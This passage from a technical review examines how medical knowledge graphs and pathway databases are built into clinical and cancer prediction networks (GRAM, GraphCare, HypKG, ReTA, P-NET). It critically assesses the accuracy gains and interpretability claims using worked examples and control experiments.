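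| Newer model | Data and score | No ontology | GRAM | Newer model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAME | Medicaid, precision at 5 | 0.545 | 0.583 | 0.611 |
| KAME | MIMIC-III, precision at 5 | 0.658 | 0.700 | 0.710 |
| LINKO | MIMIC-III, AUPRC | 0.282 | 0.290 | 0.318 |
| LINKO | MIMIC-IV, AUPRC | 0.285 | 0.300 | 0.324 |
| MedCO | MIMIC-III, AUPRC | 0.410 | 0.417 | 0.472 |
| MedCO | MIMIC-IV, AUPRC | 0.451 | 0.463 | 0.500 |
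| SMI | MIMIC-IV, AUROC for death | 0.861 | 0.791 | 0.874 |

GRAM usually improves slightly on the same network without an ontology. In the KAME experiments, it beat a plain recurrent network in 35 of 36 comparisons. Adding it to a transformer raised AUPRC by 0.7 to 1.4 points. These gains are much smaller than the increase from 0.073 to 0.179 in the original GRAM paper, though that result was for one band of rare diagnoses and used the co-occurrence initialisation. Ma and colleagues' description of their GRAM baseline doesn't mention this initialisation.

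Making better use of the patient's history could improve predictions more than adding the ontology does. On the large Medicaid dataset, a recurrent network with attention over past visits and no medical knowledge beat GRAM on every overall score that Ma and colleagues report, although GRAM was more accurate for the rarest quarter of diagnoses. On the much smaller MIMIC-III dataset, GRAM clearly beat that network, with a precision at 5 of 0.700 against 0.616. This fits the original argument that an ontology helps most when data are scarce. The SMI result, where GRAM trails badly, is harder to interpret because it compares an ontology with a different source of knowledge, the vast body of medical text on which BioBERT had already been trained.

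These reruns are a weak basis for ranking the models. In each one, the researchers compared GRAM with their own model. Choi and colleagues searched 100 combinations of settings for each experiment, while Ma and colleagues used the same embedding size, dropout and regularisation for every model. The diagnosis targets also range from 155 broad categories to several thousand individual codes. The order of the older models changes too. KAME outperformed GRAM in its own paper, did worse than GRAM on both datasets in the LINKO paper, and did better on only one of the two datasets in the MedCO paper.

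All four of these sets of comparisons also leave out SimpleRollUp and RandomDAG, the two most revealing baselines from 2016. We therefore don't know whether the newer models would beat a simple lookup of parent categories on the same tasks, or how much accuracy they would lose if their medical relations were wrong.

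## Giving each patient a knowledge graph

A disease hierarchy records only which diseases are kinds of others. It places *E. coli* septicaemia close to other infections of the blood, but doesn't link it to the antibiotics that treat it, the organ failure it can cause or the diabetes that makes it more likely. Clinicians rely on such relations all the time. *Marrying Medical Domain Knowledge With Deep Learning on Electronic Health Records* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2020) listed the inability to use them, for example the fact that one disease causes another, among the main limitations of existing models.

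Adding these relations makes it harder to choose what to include. A hierarchy gives each diagnosis a handful of ancestors, while a general medical graph can have millions of facts, most of them irrelevant to any one patient. In *GRAPHCARE*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by building a separate graph for each patient from facts about that patient's diagnoses, procedures and drugs.

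### From GPT-4 and the UMLS to one patient's graph

GraphCare first converts the codes in the records into 785 broader concepts (285 conditions, 231 procedures and 269 drug groups). For each concept, Jiang and colleagues asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4 for 100 triples and repeated the request three times. For tuberculosis, the triples include (tuberculosis, may be treated with, antibiotics) and (tuberculosis, affects, lungs). They also matched each concept to the closest UMLS entity and took every triple that directly involves that entity. GPT-4 supplied about 66,000 triples and the UMLS about 29,000.

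Many of these triples use different words for the same thing, so the next step is to cluster their entities and relations. A text-embedding model gives each one an embedding, and an algorithm merges those that are closer together than a set threshold. A threshold of 0.20 put "humidity" in the same cluster as "fever and night sweats", while 0.05 kept "heat and sweating" out of that cluster. The researchers chose 0.15, which left 6,355 nodes and 40,496 triples.

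A medical professional reviewed GPT-4's triples for 50 concepts of each type and rated their factual accuracy at 4.5 to 4.7 out of 5. With medical advice, the researchers also removed 27 clusters and another 539 triples that seemed inaccurate or misleading. Much of GraphCare's knowledge therefore comes from a language model whose output people have checked, rather than from a source that experts wrote.

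GraphCare builds a patient's graph by merging the triples for all the concepts in the record. Each visit has its own subgraph, and GraphCare links nodes in different visits if they are linked in the shared graph. A concept adds at least 50 triples on average, so most nodes in a patient's graph come from outside the record.

### One update with numbers

GraphCare computes attention weights for both nodes and visits. Let $g_j$ be a row of numbers with a 1 for each node in visit $j$ and a 0 for every other node in the shared graph. For a patient with $J$ visits, the weights are

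$$\alpha_j = \text{softmax}(W_\alpha g_j + b_\alpha), \qquad \beta_j = e^{-\gamma(J-j)} \tanh(w_\beta^\top g_j + b_j)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ contains a weight $\alpha_{j,k}$ for each node $k$. The visit weight $\beta_j$ is a single number, which can be negative. The exponential factor favours recent visits only slightly. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the setting used for predicting death, the factor for the second-to-last visit is 0.99.

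The update then works as in other graph neural networks, except that it weights the nodes by attention and also includes embeddings for the links:

$$h_k' = \text{ReLU}\Big(W \sum_{j,\,k'} \big(\alpha_{j,k'}\,\beta_j\, h_{k'} + w_{kk'}\, r_{kk'}\big) + b\Big)$$

The sum covers node $k$ and its neighbours in all visits. $r_{kk'}$ is the embedding of the link between $k$ and $k'$, and $w_{kk'}$ is its learned weight. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

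Suppose that the invented patient's graph has only three nodes. The first visit contains diabetes. The second contains septicaemia and an imported node, "organ failure", which no doctor recorded. Septicaemia has a "causes" link to organ failure and a "raises the risk of" link from diabetes. With visit weights of 0.5 and 0.8, the sum for septicaemia might be:

| Term | Weight | Embedding | Contribution |
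|---|---|---|---|
| Septicaemia itself | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | (1.0, 0.2) | (0.40, 0.08) |
| Organ failure | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | (0.6, 1.0) | (0.24, 0.40) |
| Diabetes | 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5 | (0.4, −0.6) | (0.20, −0.30) |
| Link "causes" | 0.4 | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.04, 0.20) |
| Link "raises the risk of" | 0.2 | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.06, 0.02) |
| Sum | | | (0.94, 0.40) |

If $W$ leaves its input unchanged and $b$ is zero, the new embedding of septicaemia is (0.94, 0.40). The second number has doubled from 0.2, and the largest contribution to it came from a condition that nobody had diagnosed. (In the real model, attention is spread over thousands of nodes, so each weight is far smaller.)

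After the updates, GraphCare averages the embeddings of all the nodes and separately averages those of the recorded concepts. It joins the two averages and passes them to a small network that makes the prediction. Organ failure therefore affects the prediction through both septicaemia's updated embedding and the average over all nodes.

To explain a prediction, Jiang and colleagues give each node an importance score, the product of its node weight and its visit weight, added up over visits and layers:

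$$I_k = \sum_l \sum_j \beta_j^{(l)} \alpha_{j,k}^{(l)}$$

In the example, diabetes scores 0.5 and the other two nodes 0.4. But organ failure changed the embedding of septicaemia more than diabetes did, because its contribution has a length of 0.47, compared with 0.36 for diabetes. The score doesn't account for the embeddings or anything after the attention step, so a clinician can't use it to determine how much a node changed the risk estimate, or even whether the node raised or lowered it.

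A link's score is its learned weight, $w_{kk'}$, summed over layers. These weights belong to the shared graph, so a link has the same score for every patient whose graph includes it.

### How much accuracy improved

Jiang and colleagues tested predictions of death at the next visit, readmission within 15 days, length of stay and the drugs prescribed. The scores below are AUROC multiplied by 100. The last column gives the paper's percentages, which are relative gains over the average baseline, so they look larger than the gains in points over the best baseline.

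| Data | Task | Best baseline | GraphCare | Gain in points | Gain in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Death | 61.5 | 70.3 | 8.8 | 17.6% |
| | Readmission | 66.7 | 69.7 | 3.0 | 6.6% |
| | Length of stay | 78.3 | 81.4 | 3.1 | 4.1% |
| | Drugs | 94.6 | 95.5 | 0.9 | 2.1% |
| MIMIC-IV | Death | 69.6 | 73.1 | 3.5 | 7.9% |
| | Readmission | 66.3 | 68.5 | 2.2 | 3.8% |
| | Length of stay | 79.5 | 81.7 | 2.2 | 3.5% |
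| | Drugs | 94.3 | 95.4 | 1.1 | 1.8% |

GraphCare scored highest on every task, but its gain in predicting death on MIMIC-III is an outlier. Patients in that dataset averaged 1.24 visits, and a patient with one visit has no next visit to predict. That leaves about 8,700 cases, a tenth of them for testing. AUPRC, which suits rare outcomes better, rose from 13.2 for the best baseline to 16.7, a real improvement, though most alarms would still be false.

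GraphCare also performed well with very little data. Trained on 36 patients, or 0.1% of the training data, it predicted length of stay about as accurately as StageNet, the best baseline, did when trained on roughly 720. GRAM also performed fairly well with small samples, as expected of a model designed to share information between codes.

GraphCare's lead was smaller in a later comparison by other researchers. In *Import What You Need*, Chen, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues (2026) tested it on predicting the diagnoses at the next visit, and gave all the graph-based models the same graph, PrimeKG. GraphCare's AUPRC was 1.4 points above a plain transformer's on MIMIC-III and 2.2 points above on MIMIC-IV. On MIMIC-IV it did worse than G-BERT and HAP, which use only a hierarchy. The task and graph differed from those in the original study, so this doesn't contradict the original results, but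 it suggests that richer relations are not always better than the "is a kind of" relations in a hierarchy.

### Is it the knowledge or the larger model?

GraphCare differs from its baselines in more than the medical facts it uses. Its network is different, and its embeddings start from a language model trained on a huge amount of text. Its attention matrix, $W_\alpha$, has a row and a column for each of the 6,355 nodes, or about 40 million weights. Neither the comparison with the baselines nor the experiment with 36 patients can show which of these differences helped.

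Three other experiments are more informative. In one, Jiang and colleagues kept the recorded concepts in place and varied the share of the imported graph from 0% to 100%. At 0%, the model is of the same kind but has no imported facts. Performance on MIMIC-III rose with the size of the graph, and the combined graph did better than the GPT-4 or UMLS graph alone. This is good evidence that the imported graph helped. But a larger graph also gives the model more inputs and more usable attention weights, so a random graph might have produced some of the rise.

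Another experiment extended the UMLS part by a second step, to the neighbours of each concept's neighbours, picking five further triples at random for each neighbour. The combined graph grew from 40,496 triples to 104,460, yet performance fell on all four tasks and both datasets. On MIMIC-III, the AUROC for predicting death fell from 70.3 to 68.4. The added facts came from the same curated source, so the problem was probably that they were irrelevant rather than false.

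The clustering experiment is the most surprising. With the triples from GPT-4, the AUROC for death on validation data was 61.3 at the strictest threshold, which left 29,681 clusters, and 69.6 with 4,599 clusters. The source triples were the same, so the difference of more than eight points came from how the program merged them. Medical facts may not help the network much if each one appears under a different name.

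Jiang and colleagues also tried five graph networks on the same patient graphs. For predicting death on MIMIC-III, the AUROC ranged from 67.3 to 70.3, and even the lowest was well above the best baseline. Their own attention design therefore accounts for only part of the gain. None of these experiments includes a control with random knowledge, so they don't test whether the facts need to be true.

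### One patient's picture

The main text's evidence for interpretability is a picture of one patient's graph. GraphCare correctly predicted that this patient would die, and all the baselines got it wrong. Nodes with higher importance scores are drawn larger and darker, and "deadly cancer" is among the prominent ones. Jiang and colleagues say this shows that the model identifies relevant nodes.

The recorded conditions that the researchers name for this patient are pneumonia and bronchiectasis, a disease in which the airways are permanently widened. The picture also shows a "lung cancer" node that connects these two and links to "deadly cancer" and "mortality", so a doctor who saw it might conclude that the patient had cancer. But every recorded condition in GraphCare is a CCS category, and CCS has no category called "deadly cancer". That node almost certainly came from the imported graph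 and expresses a general association, not a finding about this patient.

The recorded diagnosis is also uncertain. CCS puts bronchiectasis in the same category as chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which is far more common, so the patient may have had only COPD.

Two design choices could have made "deadly cancer" prominent before the model learned anything from patients. GPT-4 was prompted for relationships that would help with healthcare prediction, with mortality prediction as an example. This encourages nodes such as "mortality", the outcome to be predicted.

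The other choice is how to initialize the attention. The researchers compared every node's embedding with that of a chosen phrase, which for conditions in the mortality task was "terminal condition". They scaled the similarities to between 0 and 1 and used them as the initial diagonal of $W_\alpha$. If the biases start at zero, a node in the patient's graph begins with attention proportional to $e^{w}$, where $w$ is its scaled similarity, so the most similar node starts with up to 2.7 times the attention of the least similar one. All nodes in a visit share the same visit weight, so their initial attention within the visit ranks them by similarity to "terminal condition".

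Training can change these weights, so the final picture may reflect real patterns in the data. But "deadly cancer" would have had a high score from the start. Removing this initialisation lowered the AUROC for death on MIMIC-III by only 0.8 points, but the researchers don't show whether the same nodes would still have stood out. Comparing the picture with one from an untrained model and one from a model that started with equal weights would help settle this.

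Jiang and colleagues also removed the "lung cancer" node and report a "noticeable impact on the model's performance", but give no figure. If removing a node changes the prediction, the model was using something about that node, but this doesn't show that the patient had the disease or that the node's medical meaning mattered. Removing a node also deletes its links and changes the averages, so removing almost any well-connected node might have some effect.

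One way to check is to delete other inputs at random for comparison. Zheng and Tseng (2026), in *Graph-Enhanced Disease Trajectory Discovery and Temporal Endpoint Forecasting*, did this with common disease sequences extracted from MIMIC-IV. Deleting the sequence with the most attention changed the predicted probability of a disease by 0.0070 on average, compared with 0.0011 for a random sequence. The sequences with the most attention were therefore more influential, though the effect was small. Yet the model predicted the timing of diseases about equally well when they replaced the sequences with tokens that had no medical content, which shows that a network can depend on an extra input without depending on its meaning.

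### Letting a physician change the record

Li and colleagues had already built a system in which doctors could run such tests themselves. After each medical event, their LSTM attends to that event's neighbours in KnowLife, a public medical graph, and takes their weighted combination as an extra input. The weights depend on the patient's history so far, so the model can weight the same diagnosis's neighbours differently for different patients. The model produces separate outputs for the event and for the graph, so the system can show how much each contributed.

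They tested it on 554 patients with heart failure and 1,662 controls. Using records up to a week before diagnosis, the model reached an AUROC of 0.786 with the graph and 0.766 without it. For predictions made up to 120 days ahead, the graph added 1.3 to 2.1 points. Removing the graph also removes the attention module, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the facts from that of the added capacity either.

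The visual system, DG-Viz, displays a patient's visits, the contribution of each code and the code's neighbours in the graph. A doctor can remove codes or add drugs and see how the predicted risk changes. A physician who had helped to design the system tested it. For atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, the neighbours included its treatments and made sense. For oedema, or swelling, they included ulcerative colitis and cerebral abscess, which have no strong relationship with heart failure. Showing irrelevant neighbours is useful because it lets a doctor spot questionable inputs to the model that they might miss in a polished explanation.

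The experiments with drugs are harder to interpret. Adding a calcium channel blocker, which lowers blood pressure, reduced the predicted risk for one patient, while adding a loop diuretic increased it for some others. Doctors prescribe loop diuretics for the symptoms of heart failure, so a prescription can be an early sign of the disease. Li and colleagues rebalanced the training data to keep the model from counting treatment as a cause. A doctor still cannot read the changed risk as the effect of giving the drug, because the edit only shows how the model responds to a different record.

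The physician nonetheless described DG-Viz as a way of "proving" to doctors that the predicted risk is valid, which it cannot do. The physician also thought the display contained a lot of information and needed substantial explanation.

### One graph for all patients

Xie, Han and colleagues (2025) object in *HypKG* that separate graphs keep a model from learning across patients. HypKG instead puts all patients into one hypergraph, a graph in which a single link can join any number of nodes. Each medical code is a node, and each visit is a link that joins its codes. The model repeatedly updates each visit's embedding from that visit's codes, and each code's embedding from all the visits in which it occurs.

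The medical knowledge enters only through the starting embeddings of the codes, which come from iBKH, a biomedical graph with more than 48 million triples. Xie and colleagues first used GPT-4 to match the codes to entities in iBKH, then computed the entities' embeddings from their relations. They tested HypKG on 25 conditions in MIMIC-III and on cognitive impairment after a stroke in PROMOTE, a private dataset of 7,780 patients. The scores are AUROC multiplied by 100.

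| Model | MIMIC-III | PROMOTE |
|---|---|---|
| HypKG | 84.26 | 67.37 |
| HypKG with the graph embeddings shuffled among codes | 83.15 | 65.42 |
| HypKG with random starting embeddings | 78.43 | 56.33 |
| Best standard model, using the codes alone | 83.21 | 65.01 |

The average relative gains highlighted in the paper, 12.15% and 9.66%, are over models that simply average a patient's graph embeddings. HypKG beat the best standard model that used no graph by 1.1 points on MIMIC-III and 2.4 on PROMOTE.

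In the shuffled version, each code received a real embedding from the graph, but usually one that belonged to a different entity. Septicaemia, for example, might have had the embedding of a sleeping pill. This version kept about four fifths of the gain over random embeddings. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that HypKG is robust to errors in matching codes to the graph, but it also means that most of the gain did not depend on giving each code the right knowledge. The graph embeddings may simply have had a better scale or spread for training.

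The random version also seems unusually weak, because HypEHR, another hypergraph model without a medical graph, scored 82.19 on MIMIC-III. The fairest estimate of what correct knowledge added is therefore the gap between the real and shuffled embeddings, which is 1.1 points on MIMIC-III and 2.0 on PROMOTE.

Training also changes what the embeddings represent. Xie and colleagues list pairs of concepts whose embeddings became much more similar, such as insulin and the painkiller acetaminophen. These drugs do not interact directly, but many patients in the hospital receive both. So after training, closeness between two concepts can reflect hospital habits as well as medical relations. The list of prescriptions also pairs urethral stricture with pulmonary tuberculosis. These are diseases, so the matching step probably linked two drugs to the wrong entities.

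Adding more of the graph did not help here either. Placing neighbouring entities from iBKH directly into the visits lowered AUROC on MIMIC-III from 84.26 to 83.60.

### Learning when to leave knowledge out

If irrelevant facts do harm, a model might do better by importing knowledge only for some visits. ReTA, the model that Chen and colleagues present, learns to make that choice. Its base graph contains a visit's diagnosis codes and their CCS ancestors. For each visit, it can do one of three things:

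- "Soft import" adds the same adjustment, based on a short medical summary, to the embeddings of all the codes in the visit.
- "Hard import" adds a small group of nodes and links to the visit's graph.
- "Skip" adds nothing.

The summaries and links come from a pool prepared in advance. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, wrote a definition and a list of complications for each diagnosis, and a program kept only the links that PrimeKG or CCS supported.

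ReTA learns the choice by reinforcement learning. The reward for a visit is

$$r = (L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}}) - 0.1 \times \frac{\text{nodes added by hard import}}{\text{nodes already in the visit}}$$

where $L$ is the prediction error (cross-entropy loss) without and with the imported knowledge. Suppose that hard import adds 8 nodes to a visit that has 40, and reduces the error from 0.50 to 0.49. The reward is 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01. Skipping always earns zero, so it would have been the better choice.

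On MIMIC-IV, ReTA skipped knowledge import for 31.2% of visits, used soft import for 34.8%, and used hard import for 34.0%. Its AUPRC for predicting the next visit's diagnoses was 34.2 on MIMIC-III and 35.2 on MIMIC-IV, which is 1.81 and 2.08 points higher than KARE, the best earlier model in the comparison. When Chen and colleagues retrained ReTA without the option to skip, AUPRC on MIMIC-IV fell by 0.64 points, so skipping helped but accounts for less than a third of the gain over KARE on that dataset.

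They also shuffled which visits received each action while keeping the overall rates the same. AUPRC fell by 1.09 points on MIMIC-III and 1.40 on MIMIC-IV, so it mattered where the model imported knowledge and in what form. The facts in the pool stayed correct and only their assignment to visits changed, so this is not a random-knowledge control. Even with shuffled actions, ReTA was about 0.7 points ahead of KARE on both datasets.

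The benefit was larger for rare diagnoses. On MIMIC-IV, ReTA led KARE by 2.0 points for diagnoses with more than 500 occurrences and by 3.5 for those with fewer than five. But the knowledge about rare diagnoses was less reliable. Two physicians checked 240 entries from the pool and found major errors in 0.8% of those for common diagnoses and 2.5% of those for rare ones.

ReTA's choices give clinicians a modest but useful explanation. If the model skips a visit, it adds no facts from the pool at that visit, so an explanation that cites a fact imported there would be wrong. Facts imported at earlier visits can still affect the prediction, because the model also attends to its embeddings of past visits. GraphCare's importance scores can't rule out any imported fact in this way, because its imported nodes always take part in the computation. But a skip doesn't mean that ReTA's confidence was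 justified. The model skips most often when its initial prediction looks certain, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this fails when the prediction is confidently wrong. For death and readmission, the uncertainty measure is just the predicted chance that the event will not happen, so a patient with a very high predicted chance of survival is scored as one of the most uncertain cases.

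## Networks whose hidden units stand for genes and pathways

The models described so far use medical facts to change the numbers a network works with. Their hidden units, the intermediate values computed between input and output, don't stand for anything in particular. Cancer researchers have often instead used knowledge to decide which hidden units a network has and which of them can connect. Each unit is named after a gene or a pathway. After training, the researchers rank the units by importance, and if "cell cycle" ranks highly, they infer that the cell cycle matters in the disease.

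Researchers usually call these models visible or biologically informed neural networks. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 papers on them, more than half of which dealt with cancer.

### A layer with most of its connections removed

In an ordinary layer, every unit receives a weighted sum of all the units in the layer before it. A masked layer removes most of these connections. Its mask, $M$, is a table with a 1 wherever a curated database lists a gene as part of a pathway and a 0 everywhere else. The layer computes

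$$y = f\big((M \circ W)^\top x + b\big)$$

where $x$ holds the values of the genes, $W$ the learned weights and $b$ a constant for each pathway. The symbol $\circ$ means that the two tables are multiplied entry by entry, and $f$ is often tanh. A weight with a 0 in the mask has no effect, and training can't restore it.

Suppose a small network has four genes and two simplified pathways. "Growth signalling" contains AR and PTEN, and "p53 signalling" contains PTEN, TP53 and MDM4.

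| Gene | Value | Weight to growth signalling | Weight to p53 signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5, masked to 0 |
| PTEN | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| TP53 | 0.2 | 0.3, masked to 0 | −0.7 |
| MDM4 | 0.5 | 0.9, masked to 0 | 0.6 |

If the constants are zero, the two units take the values

$$\tanh(0.80 + 0.30) \approx 0.80, \qquad \tanh(0.20 - 0.14 + 0.30) \approx 0.35$$

Without the mask, AR would also feed into p53 signalling and raise its value from 0.35 to 0.70.

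The mask in this example keeps five of eight weights, but real masks remove nearly all weights. *Pathway-Masked Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks Yield an Interpretable Transcriptomic Score Associated with Colorectal Cancer* describes a 2026 model that connects 9,749 genes to 1,792 pathways and keeps 0.44% of the possible weights.

The mask makes the p53 unit depend only on the three genes listed for it, but the unit's value may not measure how active p53 signalling is in the tumour, because training adjusts the weights only to predict the outcome. A pathway unit can also mostly reflect a single gene. In this example, AR supplies 0.8 of the 1.1 that enters the growth signalling unit, so the unit could rank highly because of AR alone.

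### From yeast to human immune cells

*Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function of a cell* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes DCell, an early model of this kind that uses a yeast cell's genes to predict how fast it grows. Its units represent 2,526 subsystems of the cell, and 484 of them accounted for 80% of the importance for predicting growth. The review *Incorporating biological structure into machine learning models in biomedicine* describes DCell's accuracy as comparable to an unconstrained network's. But DCell was trained on several million genotypes, whereas a medical study may have only a few hundred patients.

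Fortelny and Bock (2020), in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, built networks for human cell data in which each hidden unit represents a protein or gene, and each connection represents a regulatory relationship from a public database. One network used the gene activity of single cells to predict whether their T cell receptor, which detects foreign molecules, had been stimulated. Its median AUROC was 0.984, compared with 0.948 to 0.985 for fully connected networks with the same number of units. The best fully connected network had 151 times as many connections.

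The units' importance was unreliable even when the network was accurate. In a simulated network where two units carried the same information, some training runs gave more weight to one unit and some to the other, and the correlation between their weights across runs was −0.79. Fortelny and Bock raised it to 0.99 by training with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that the network can't depend on any one of them. On the T cell data, 10% dropout raised the median correlation between retrained networks from 0.74 to 0.91, with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout makes explanations more stable by changing the network itself, so that it relies on several units.

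### P-NET and prostate cancer

P-NET is the most prominent medical model of this type. It estimates whether a prostate tumour is primary or castration-resistant, meaning that it has become resistant to treatments that lower male hormones. In *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained P-NET on tumour DNA from 1,013 patients, of whom 680 had primary cancers and 333 had castration-resistant cancers.

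Each gene has three inputs, which record whether the tumour has a mutation in that gene, many extra copies of it or a deletion of it. These inputs connect only to that gene's unit. The 9,229 gene units connect to their Reactome pathways, and five layers of pathways lead from narrow processes to broad ones. Elmarakeby and colleagues report 3,007 pathways, while Esser-Skala and Fortelny, who reran the code, report 3,073. The masks leave about 71,000 weights, compared with more than 270 million in a fully connected network with the same units.

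P-NET also makes a prediction after each hidden layer and averages these predictions to get the final one. A gene can therefore affect the result without going through any pathway, so the pathway units don't account for the whole prediction. *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework* describes a newer version that learns how much weight to give each layer's prediction.

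On the test patients, P-NET had an AUROC of 0.93 and an AUPRC of 0.88, better than logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines. In two other groups of patients, it correctly classified 73% of primary tumours and 80% of metastatic ones. Patients with primary tumours whom P-NET wrongly classified as resistant were more likely to have a biochemical recurrence, a return of the cancer that shows up in blood tests.

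The researchers tested what the sparse design contributed by comparing P-NET with a fully connected network that had the same number of weights. They trained both on samples of 100 to 811 patients. P-NET's average AUROC was higher at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only up to 500 patients. As with GRAM, the benefit was clearest when data were scarce.

But the comparison puts the fully connected network at a disadvantage. P-NET has 27,687 inputs, three for each gene, and a fully connected layer that takes all of them can have only two or three units with 71,000 weights. A larger fully connected network, with 14 million weights, also did worse than P-NET, but it had far more weights to learn from the same patients. Neither comparison shows how much of P-NET's advantage comes from having few connections and how much from having the right ones.

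### How P-NET scores its units

Elmarakeby and colleagues ranked the units with DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's output for a patient, $t$, with its output for a reference input, $t_0$. DeepLIFT divides the difference among the units of a layer:

$$t - t_0 = \sum_i C_i$$

For example, if the output is 0.80 for a patient and 0.30 for the reference, the scores of all the genes add up to 0.50. Unlike GraphCare's importance scores, DeepLIFT scores take account of all the computation between a unit and the output, but they depend on the choice of reference and on DeepLIFT's rule for dividing the difference.

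P-NET's published rankings describe the test patients as a group. The researchers added up each unit's scores across these patients, then took the absolute value of the total. If a gene raised the estimate for some patients and lowered it for others, its scores could cancel out and leave it near the bottom of the ranking. A doctor therefore can't use the ranking to explain one patient's prediction, although each patient's scores are calculated before they are added up.

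The top genes included AR, PTEN, RB1 and TP53, all known drivers of prostate cancer, and some less expected ones, such as MDM4. When the researchers disabled MDM4 in four lines of prostate cancer cells, the cells' viability fell by about 50–80%. A drug that blocks the MDM4 protein worked better on cells with normal TP53 than on cells with mutated TP53, as would be expected from MDM4's known role in suppressing p53.

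These experiments support MDM4 as a treatment target, and P-NET helped the researchers notice it. They are weaker evidence for P-NET's explanations in general, because one successful follow-up doesn't show how often a highly ranked gene matters. Extra copies of MDM4 were also much more common in the resistant tumours, so a simple count for each gene could have identified it too. The experiments also didn't test the importance of any pathway unit.

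### Why well-connected units score highly

Reactome contains far more information about some genes and processes than others, partly because scientists have studied those more. In a masked network, this unevenness becomes part of the architecture. A unit with many incoming paths can receive signals from more inputs, so it may look important regardless of the disease the network is applied to.

Fortelny and Bock used a simulated network to show that wiring can affect the weights a network learns. Although every input predicted the outcome equally well, unit B, which received information from eight lower units, got a higher weight than unit A, which received information from two. When they changed the data so that both of A's lower units were predictive but only a minority of B's were, the weights reflected both the data and the wiring.

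Their remedy was to subtract the score that a unit gets from its position alone. Suppose units A and B score 4 and 5 on the real data, and 2 and 8 on the control data, where all inputs are equally informative. B has the higher raw score, but the corrected scores are +2 for A and −3 for B, so A is more important than its position would predict and B is less important.

The researchers who built P-NET already corrected for well-connected units. They divided a unit's score by its number of direct connections if that number was more than five standard deviations above the average. Esser-Skala and Fortelny had retrained P-NET 50 times and shown that its rankings vary with the random start. They also used two controls to test whether the correction was enough.

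One control used edited inputs in which every gene had a mutation and extra copies in every metastatic tumour and neither in any primary tumour. P-NET's AUROC on these inputs was close to 1. Although any single gene could predict the outcome perfectly, some units consistently had much higher importance scores than others across the retrained networks. On real data, the top units scored far above these control scores, but many lower-ranked units did not, so their apparent importance could have come from the network's wiring.

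In the other control, the researchers kept the inputs and shuffled the labels, so that "metastatic" and "primary" were unrelated to the tumours. AUROC on test patients fell to about 0.5, but the scores were still reproducible and about as large as the real ones. A network with thousands of inputs can fit chance patterns in its training data, and units that draw on more inputs have more patterns to fit. Across all layers, the correlation with the real scores was 0.48 for the shuffled labels and 0.25 for the control with equally informative inputs.

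The scores correlated more closely with two measures of a unit's place in the whole network, reachability and betweenness, than with its number of direct connections. Reachability counts how many other units can send information to the unit through paths of any length, and betweenness reflects how many of the shortest paths go through the unit. This helps explain why P-NET's own correction failed. A pathway with only three direct inputs can still collect information from hundreds of genes if those inputs are broad pathways.

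### What the correction did to AR and TP53

To correct the scores, Esser-Skala and Fortelny averaged them over the retrained networks and subtracted the scores obtained with shuffled labels. AR, the gene for the male hormone receptor, and MDM4 kept strongly positive scores, but TP53's score became negative. The researchers concluded that TP53's importance in P-NET came from its position in the network, since it takes part in a great many processes.

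TP53 may still be important in prostate cancer despite its negative score, and Elmarakeby and colleagues list it among the genes already linked to metastatic disease. A gene can be both well connected and important, and subtraction lowers its score for being well connected. The method also forces the two sets of scores to have the same overall distribution before subtracting, so positive results for some units have to be balanced by negative results for others. TP53's negative score means that it ranked no higher than expected from its position. It doesn't measure how the predictions would change if TP53's data were removed.

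The researchers also trained P-NET to predict metastasis in four cancers: lung, breast, colorectal and prostate. The correlations between the cancers' importance scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it. The network's wiring is an obvious possible reason for similar explanations across four different diseases, and the drop supports that interpretation.

But a lower correlation doesn't prove that the explanation is better. Cancers may share some of the processes by which they spread, and a correction could remove some of this shared biology along with the bias. Subtracting one noisy score from another also adds noise, which by itself lowers correlations. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need data for which they know the right answer.

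Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025), including Elmarakeby, created such data for P-NET in *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*. They took real tumour data, randomly split the patients into two groups and changed how often one gene was mutated in one group. Whenever P-NET predicted the groups better than chance, it ranked the altered gene first. This is good evidence that its gene scores can find a strong, isolated signal.

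In the same study, genes with more frequent mutations tended to rank higher even when there was no signal, so a ranking means little if the model predicts no better than chance. Yet the researchers report that BRCA2, a known risk gene, ranked first when P-NET used only inherited variants. P-NET performed poorly on that task, so by the researchers' own account, such a ranking would not be reliable evidence.

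The other reason concerns combinations of genes. In further simulations, some genes differed between the groups only in how they varied together. With 10,000 simulated patients, P-NET could use these patterns. With 1,000, about the size of the prostate cancer dataset, making the patterns stronger generally didn't improve its predictions. With a dataset of that size, the model may mostly be adding up the effects of single genes, even though a diagram of genes joining into pathways suggests that it has learned how they work together.

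### Replacing the pathways with random groups

Shuffling the labels shows which scores come from the wiring, but testing whether the wiring has to be biologically correct requires a random-knowledge control, in which random groups of genes replace the pathways.

In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) compared 15 published models, including P-NET, with randomised versions. They kept the number of genes in each pathway but chose the genes at random. Where a model also used links between pathways, they randomised those too. They ran each version 20 times with different divisions of the patients into training and test sets. They then compared the results using a Wilcoxon test, which looks at the differences between matched runs, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distributions of scores.

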